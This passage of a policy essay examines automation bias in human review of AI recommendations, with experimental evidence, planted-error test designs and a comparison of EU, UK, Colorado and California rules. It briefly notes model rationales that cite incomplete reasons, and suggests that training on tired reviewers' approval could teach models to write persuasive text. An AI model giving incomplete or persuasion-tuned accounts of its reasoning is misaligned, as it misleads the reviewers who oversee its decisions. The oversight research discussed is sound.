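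In the jar task, leaving out the final figure made people less likely to move towards the advice, whether it was bad (57% of cases, down from 85%) or good (67%, down from 91%). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. Many seem to have decided that working out the model's answer wasn't worth the effort.

Highlighting is particularly weak for rationales because it marks words that the model found improbable, which are not necessarily the doubtful facts. "The claimant walks to the shops" is true and would probably stay unmarked, and the remark about the medication can't be highlighted because it was left out. A single confidence figure for the whole recommendation would avoid this problem, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive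 systems. Even a simulated figure didn't clearly help in Buçinca's experiment, where people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did not do detectably better than people who saw only the explanation.

Estimates from other models may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating averaged across three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

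This is one of the better results for any remedy, and physicians didn't have to do the whole task twice. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The score also doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations the physicians accepted. An office would need to watch for wrong recommendations marked with a green light, because the light could make caseworkers even less likely to open the file.

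### Rationales on request and page links

An office might lose nothing by hiding the rationale behind a button at first. At MIT Solve, rationales made screeners more likely to follow subjective rejections without improving their choices. Buçinca's experiment doesn't test this idea, because its button hid the recommendation as well as the explanation. Caseworkers might also accept the bare recommendation without opening either the rationale or the file. In Chan's lending experiment, fewer than half of the participants chose to see an explanation. The office could make the button appear only after the caseworker has opened the doctor's letter, though the caseworker might open the letter without reading it.

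Page links reduce the effort of checking, and sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim's experiment. But a link can also persuade people who never open it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. An office can test for this by sending caseworkers some links to pages that don't support the claim, and counting how many they report.

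To help caseworkers find omissions as well, the software could list the pages that the rationale does not cite. For the disability claim, the list would contain page two of the letter, where the caseworker needs to look. For a 60-page file, the list might contain 50 pages and be too long to help, unless the software picked out medical evidence or recent documents.

### Time limits

All of these changes work only if reviewers have enough time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied experts under time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

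With the AI, the average error in the experts' estimates fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But laboratories often need these estimates to determine whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong.

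Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 bad switches in 560 assessments as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is much lower than a wrong-acceptance rate would be, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was initially wrong. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway.

The countdown did not make bad switches more common, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases this could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

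The effect is modest, but it may understate the problem in a benefits office. An expert can form some opinion of an image in ten seconds, but a caseworker with two minutes for a letter that takes ten has to skip part of it. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

### Skill and attention

Even with enough time, reviewers may become worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare cases when they have to step in. Caseworkers who spend three years approving recommendations may forget how to decide a difficult claim from the evidence, and new caseworkers may never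 learn how.

They also warn that training on human approval could make this worse, because tired reviewers who accept anything fluent would teach the next model to write that way. A benefits office could contribute by sending the supplier its acceptance records as evidence of quality.

The paper makes an argument but doesn't test it. It concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision, and some of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own work. One study it cites found lower brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show that they would miss an error in a file. Its argument about attention is stronger than its argument about lost skills, because the older automation experiments also found that people stop checking a machine that is usually right.

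Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. A recommendation with a rationale falls between the two. The caseworker can evaluate it, but the screen mainly prompts them to approve it.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They would also remove targets that reward volume, such as those in Cigna's monthly scorecards, and stop people from reviewing anything whose approval would benefit them. Incentives can help to a limited extent, as Marcoccia and colleagues found when they paid people for accuracy.

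If the files are a random sample, reviewing them without AI also gives the office the independent error estimate it needs to interpret its override rate. Fifty files in every 1,000 give only a rough estimate. If five of the fifty recommendations were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. But the estimate improves as files accumulate over the months, and the caseworkers stay in practice.

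Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever the office measures. For example, a caseworker who knows the software times each review can leave a file open without reading it.

### How many errors to plant

A planted-error test measures whether caseworkers catch mistakes, which is harder to fake. Neely recommends one to any executive who reports human review as a control, and Mitchell and colleagues include it in their list as "canaries". The ICO's audit guidelines, *Human review*, suggest "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The ICO also expects organisations to document their sample sizes and acceptable error rates when they test a system.

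The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *m* is the miss rate, meaning the share of planted errors that caseworkers accept, the number needed to estimate it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence is

1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ 0.10²

This is largest when *m* is 50%, where it comes to about 96. The alternative is to recheck ordinary files until enough real errors turn up. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, finding 96 wrong ones takes about 1,920 files:

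| What the office wants to know | Planted errors | Files to recheck instead |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate to within ten points | 96 | 1,920 |
| The miss rate to within five points | 384 | 7,680 |
| Whether a new procedure cut the miss rate from 50% to 40% | About 390 before and 390 after | About 7,800 before and 7,800 after |

At ten minutes a file, reviewing 96 planted cases takes 16 hours and rechecking 1,920 files takes 320 hours. The last row is for an office that wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few offices could manage that quickly, so most will have to pool results from several months or several offices to compare procedures.

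The calculation treats every planted case as independent, but some caseworkers are more careful than others. Suppose each caseworker gets five planted cases, and differences between caseworkers account for a tenth of the variation in results. The office then needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many cases, or about 135 cases across 27 caseworkers.

The office should plant correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. A caseworker who overrides everything would catch all the planted errors, and only the planted correct recommendations would show that the caseworker also rejects good advice. With both kinds, the office can calculate the wrong-acceptance rate, the right-acceptance rate and d′.

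### Realistic tests that don't harm applicants

The result depends on how well the planted errors are chosen. Almost everyone will catch a wrong claimant's name, so a high score on errors like that is meaningless. Real errors from rechecks or appeals are better. The office can also have the model argue for the wrong outcome in a settled claim, then keep only the rationales that experienced staff find believable. Some rationales should leave out evidence, as in the disability claim, because omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. To estimate a separate miss rate for omissions to within ten percentage points, the office needs about 96 of them.

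Planting too many errors would change the caseworkers' job. Adding 96 planted errors to 2,000 files with a natural error rate of 5% raises the share of wrong recommendations to about 9%, and caseworkers may notice and become warier. Adding 96 to 10,000 files raises the share only to about 6%.

Caseworkers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are part of them. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the measured miss rate could be lower than it was before testing began. If the tests continue, that extra care becomes part of the procedure and no longer distorts the measurement. But knowing about the tests doesn't guarantee vigilance. Neely points out that the physicians in the heart-sound trial knew they were in an experiment.

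The problem is bigger if caseworkers can recognise the test files, perhaps because the dates are old or the same doctor's letter keeps appearing. They might then read only those files closely and approve the rest. The office can check for this by comparing how long caseworkers spend on test files with correct recommendations and on ordinary files of similar length.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If it leads to punishment instead, caseworkers may protect themselves by overriding anything doubtful, and real claims will take longer. Five or ten planted cases are also too few to judge a caseworker fairly.

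Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of. Fully rechecking 200 ordinary files may reveal other kinds to plant in the next round. At a 5% error rate, those files would contain only about ten wrong recommendations, which is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

The office should never put a false recommendation into a live claim. If caseworkers missed half of 96 such errors, 48 people could wrongly lose a benefit. Test files should be copies of closed claims, with names and other identifying details changed. Each copy needs a hidden mark that makes the software block letters and payments and keep the decision out of official statistics and training data. Someone outside the team should check every day that the block has worked. Because a caseworker may phone the doctor named in the file, the number given should reach the person running the test, who can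 record the error as caught.

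## What the law asks of the human reviewer

The main European, British and American rules on automated decisions mostly concern what the reviewer looked at, what they knew and whether they had the power to decide differently. None of them appears to require an office to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers accept.

Many of the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a caseworker genuinely decides a disability claim, so the office has a reason to present its review as genuine. Other laws require a human reviewer whether or not the office wants one.

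### Scores that amount to decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

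The EU's data protection authorities advise that a decision is still "solely" automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without really influencing it. Otherwise, any signature would be enough to avoid the rule on solely automated decisions. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

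The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without this reading, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could reply that it hadn't made the decision.

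The judgment sets no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show that staff draw strongly on it, because they might have made many of the same decisions anyway, as MIT Solve's unaided screeners did. Wilson and colleagues provide much better evidence of influence, because shortlists changed when they reversed the AI's bias. A bank could get comparable evidence by having staff decide a random sample of applications without the score.

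A weak influence can also do harm. The professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment mostly ignored the biased AI but still picked up some of its bias. A court might well find that they had not drawn strongly on its advice.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance,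 but not ordinary insurance claims.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. Learning about automation errors only partly protected Skitka's students, and the European professionals who were warned about discrimination followed the biased AI no less than others followed the fair one. The Dutch civil servants are a hopeful exception, but they may have needed a national scandal to alert them, and an employer can't reproduce that in training.

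Under Article 14, overseers should also use whatever tools are available for interpreting the output. A supplier could offer a written rationale as such a tool. In most of the experiments with lay people, written rationales made reviewers more willing to accept wrong recommendations, so a rationale added to support oversight could weaken it.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Two people can still make the same mistake, but this rule requires a specific procedure, not just a state of mind. Lawmakers did not extend it to decisions about jobs, loans or benefits.

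### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

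The Act also relaxed the restrictions, so an organisation may now make most significant decisions without a human if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, including health data. The disability claim depends on a doctor's letter, which is health data, so whether the caseworker's involvement is meaningful matters more than it would for a loan decided on income.

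The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection gives the fullest official account of the term, but it predates the Act, and the ICO placed it under review when the Act passed. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation and consider all the available input data, as well as other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against it.

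Considering "all the available input data" is a demanding standard. It would require the caseworker to read page two, but it would not help if the office's software had given both the model and the caseworker only page one. The guidance lists automation bias and a lack of interpretability among the reasons why a review may not be meaningful. Adding more explanation to address the lack of interpretability could worsen automation bias. An office that requires reasons only when a caseworker rejects a recommendation, as the Home Office does with IPIC, would struggle to show that it met the standard.

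### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is unusually specific about what would prove that a review was real. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, public benefits and a few other matters. It covers systems whose output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

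The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters (Staney, 2026), explains that if an employer looks at a score, ranking or recommendation about a person before or while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and subject knowledge to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

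The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but records of the review would probably rebut it. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no rebuttal.

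The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for a narrower presumption, closer to the wording of the statute (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In the experiments, seeing a recommendation usually has some effect on decisions, although it doesn't change every one. The employer holds the records that could show a recommendation had no effect, so it seems fair to ask the employer for them.

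The most useful evidence is that reviewers have other information, because they catch errors mainly by checking a recommendation against something else. Reviewers also need time, but having it proves little by itself. In the lending experiment by He and colleagues, people with GPT-4's explanations took longer and still accepted more wrong predictions. Reviewers may also not use the authority they have on paper. The European volunteers, for example, said they were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. A record of overriding recommendations is weaker evidence still, because reviewers who overrode 2% of them at random would have such a record without catching more errors than chance.

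An earlier proposal, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, set out two possible standards. The first would have rewarded commit-first review by letting an employer rebut the presumption if it showed that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before the output was available. Such a record is good evidence of independence, though the judgment may still be badly informed. Under the second, the test was whether the outcome was consistent with substantial other information. The wrong refusal of the disability claim would meet that test, because it is consistent with page one of the doctor's letter.

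An employer that rebuts the presumption is exempt from the law's duties for that decision, and the person affected loses the corresponding rights. Oddly, a claimant whose caseworker carefully reads half the file and gets the decision wrong could end up with fewer rights than one whose caseworker reads nothing.

### Review on request

Someone who receives an adverse decision covered by the law can request "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly defined this as review by a trained person who can override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The adopted rules bar AI from assisting in the review. Of all the American provisions, this one fits the experimental findings best, because the reviewer works from the evidence without the AI's persuasive text.

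The human review comes late, though. The employer has 30 days to disclose the system's role and then, according to Staney, 45 days to complete a review after a request. A rejected applicant who requests a review on the day the notice arrives could wait 75 days, and somebody else may have the job by then. The right also applies only to the extent that review is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the rules specify when a company can decline.

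Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a company would break the law if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for the system's influence on an adverse outcome. Copying the model's rationale into the notice might not be enough. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model cited the debt ratio, which was a specific and clear reason but an incomplete one.

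The Act also has large gaps. It excludes tools used solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. Yet a summary that leaves out page two could steer the caseworker as much as a recommendation would. The August proposals counted any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so the Act might have covered a summary that said the claimant "can manage", but probably not one that quoted only page one. Many insurers count as compliant because of a separate Colorado law on insurers' algorithms, and most health insurers are exempt except as employers, so the Act would do little about systems like PxDx.

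Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law the Act replaced, and a court order now suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general's office has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

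### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

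This resembles Colorado's list, but it includes no presumption that an output the reviewer saw had an influence. It also doesn't require that the reviewer have enough time. A business could give a well-trained recruiter full authority and a caseload that makes analysis impossible, though it would then struggle to show that the analysis took place. If the regulations do apply, the business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, and they don't cover insurance or public benefits.

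California has had a more direct rule for health insurance since January 2025. Senate Bill 1120 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, can decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

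The statute specifies the evidence to be reviewed, so it is harder to satisfy with a signature alone. A doctor who approved PxDx-style denials in batches without opening the files would clearly not comply. But a tool may still recommend a denial and write the reasons, and a medical licence only partly protects a reviewer from relying too much on them, as the experiment with radiologists by Spitzer and colleagues showed.

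### Forty seconds

Suppose a recruiter reads a persuasive 150-word rationale for rejecting a job applicant, agrees with it and moves on after 40 seconds. At 250 words a minute, reading the rationale takes 36 seconds, which leaves four seconds for the résumé. The parallel case for the medical rule is a doctor who does the same with a request for treatment.

| Test | How it would probably treat the reviewer | Evidence that would decide it |
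|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | As a token reviewer, if this is routine | Whether the recruiter opened the résumé, and what recruiters decide without the recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One hasty decision does not prove a breach | The system's design, and the recruiter's training, authority and workload |
| UK, meaningful involvement | As not meaningfully involved | What the recruiter considered, and how far the decision rested on profiling |
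| Colorado, material influence | As influenced by the output, unless the employer proves otherwise | Records of other material, time, authority and expertise |
| California, automated decisions | As not involved, if they analysed only the rationale | What else the recruiter analysed, and whether they could change the outcome |
| California, medical necessity | As breaking the rule, if the doctor relied only on the rationale | Whether the doctor considered the patient's history and circumstances |

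These are predictions, because courts have had little chance to apply most of the tests to language models. Under several of the tests, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer looked at anything besides the rationale. The 40 seconds matter mainly as a clue to whether the recruiter did. If the recruiter had interviewed the applicant the day before, 40 seconds might be enough.

A log of opened documents would help a little to show whether recruiters reviewed the files, but an employer would find it harder to explain an excessive workload. A recruiter who spends 40 seconds on each file gets through 3,600 in a 40-hour week. An employer that assigned that many could hardly claim to have allowed time for review, however good its training.

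Suppose the recruiter instead spends ten minutes, reads the whole résumé and finds that the stated reason is true. This review would probably pass every test that applies to recruiters. But the ranking could still be biased, as in the example of the account manager jobs. Anti-discrimination law might catch that, but the tests of human review would not, because they apply to one decision at a time.

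The ten minutes also would not show how many wrong rejections the recruiter accepts. An employer could measure this by planting errors in the cases the recruiter reviews, and the results would be better proof of real review than a log or a training certificate.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that such rules can do more harm than good. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

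For example, a hypothetical agency might tolerate wrong recommendations getting through in at most 5% of cases. Its model is wrong in 10% of cases, so the agency would not use it alone, but it adopts the model with human review because it assumes reviewers will stop half of the errors. If reviewers accept 68% of wrong recommendations, as in the earlier example with 1,000 files, errors get through in 6.8% of all cases, which exceeds the agency's own limit.

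Official letters could give the same false reassurance. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft includes a sample notice informing a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student could not tell from that sentence whether the reviewer had studied the application or only clicked through it.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm. This would shift the burden from the caseworker to the institution, but it would take time and money, and an agency could choose favourable evidence.

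Human review can work under some conditions. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues caught most wrong verdicts when they had the evidence beside them. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that people can't catch errors at all. Green's objection is strongest against policies that assume the conditions for effective review are met without checking.

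Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to have a human reviewer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can play several roles, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. A claimant can ask a caseworker what the refusal was based on, explain that the medication has stopped working and expect the caseworker to answer for what they do next. This matters even if the caseworker, working alone, is no better than the model at spotting errors, because the claimant may know what the model left out.

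That argument works well for appeals but less well for routine approval beforehand, when the claimant has had no chance to speak. Most people never appeal, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed, so most errors that reviewers miss will stand. It is also unfair to hold a caseworker responsible for a decision if the office gave them 40 seconds to make it, and the person who set the caseload should be held responsible too.
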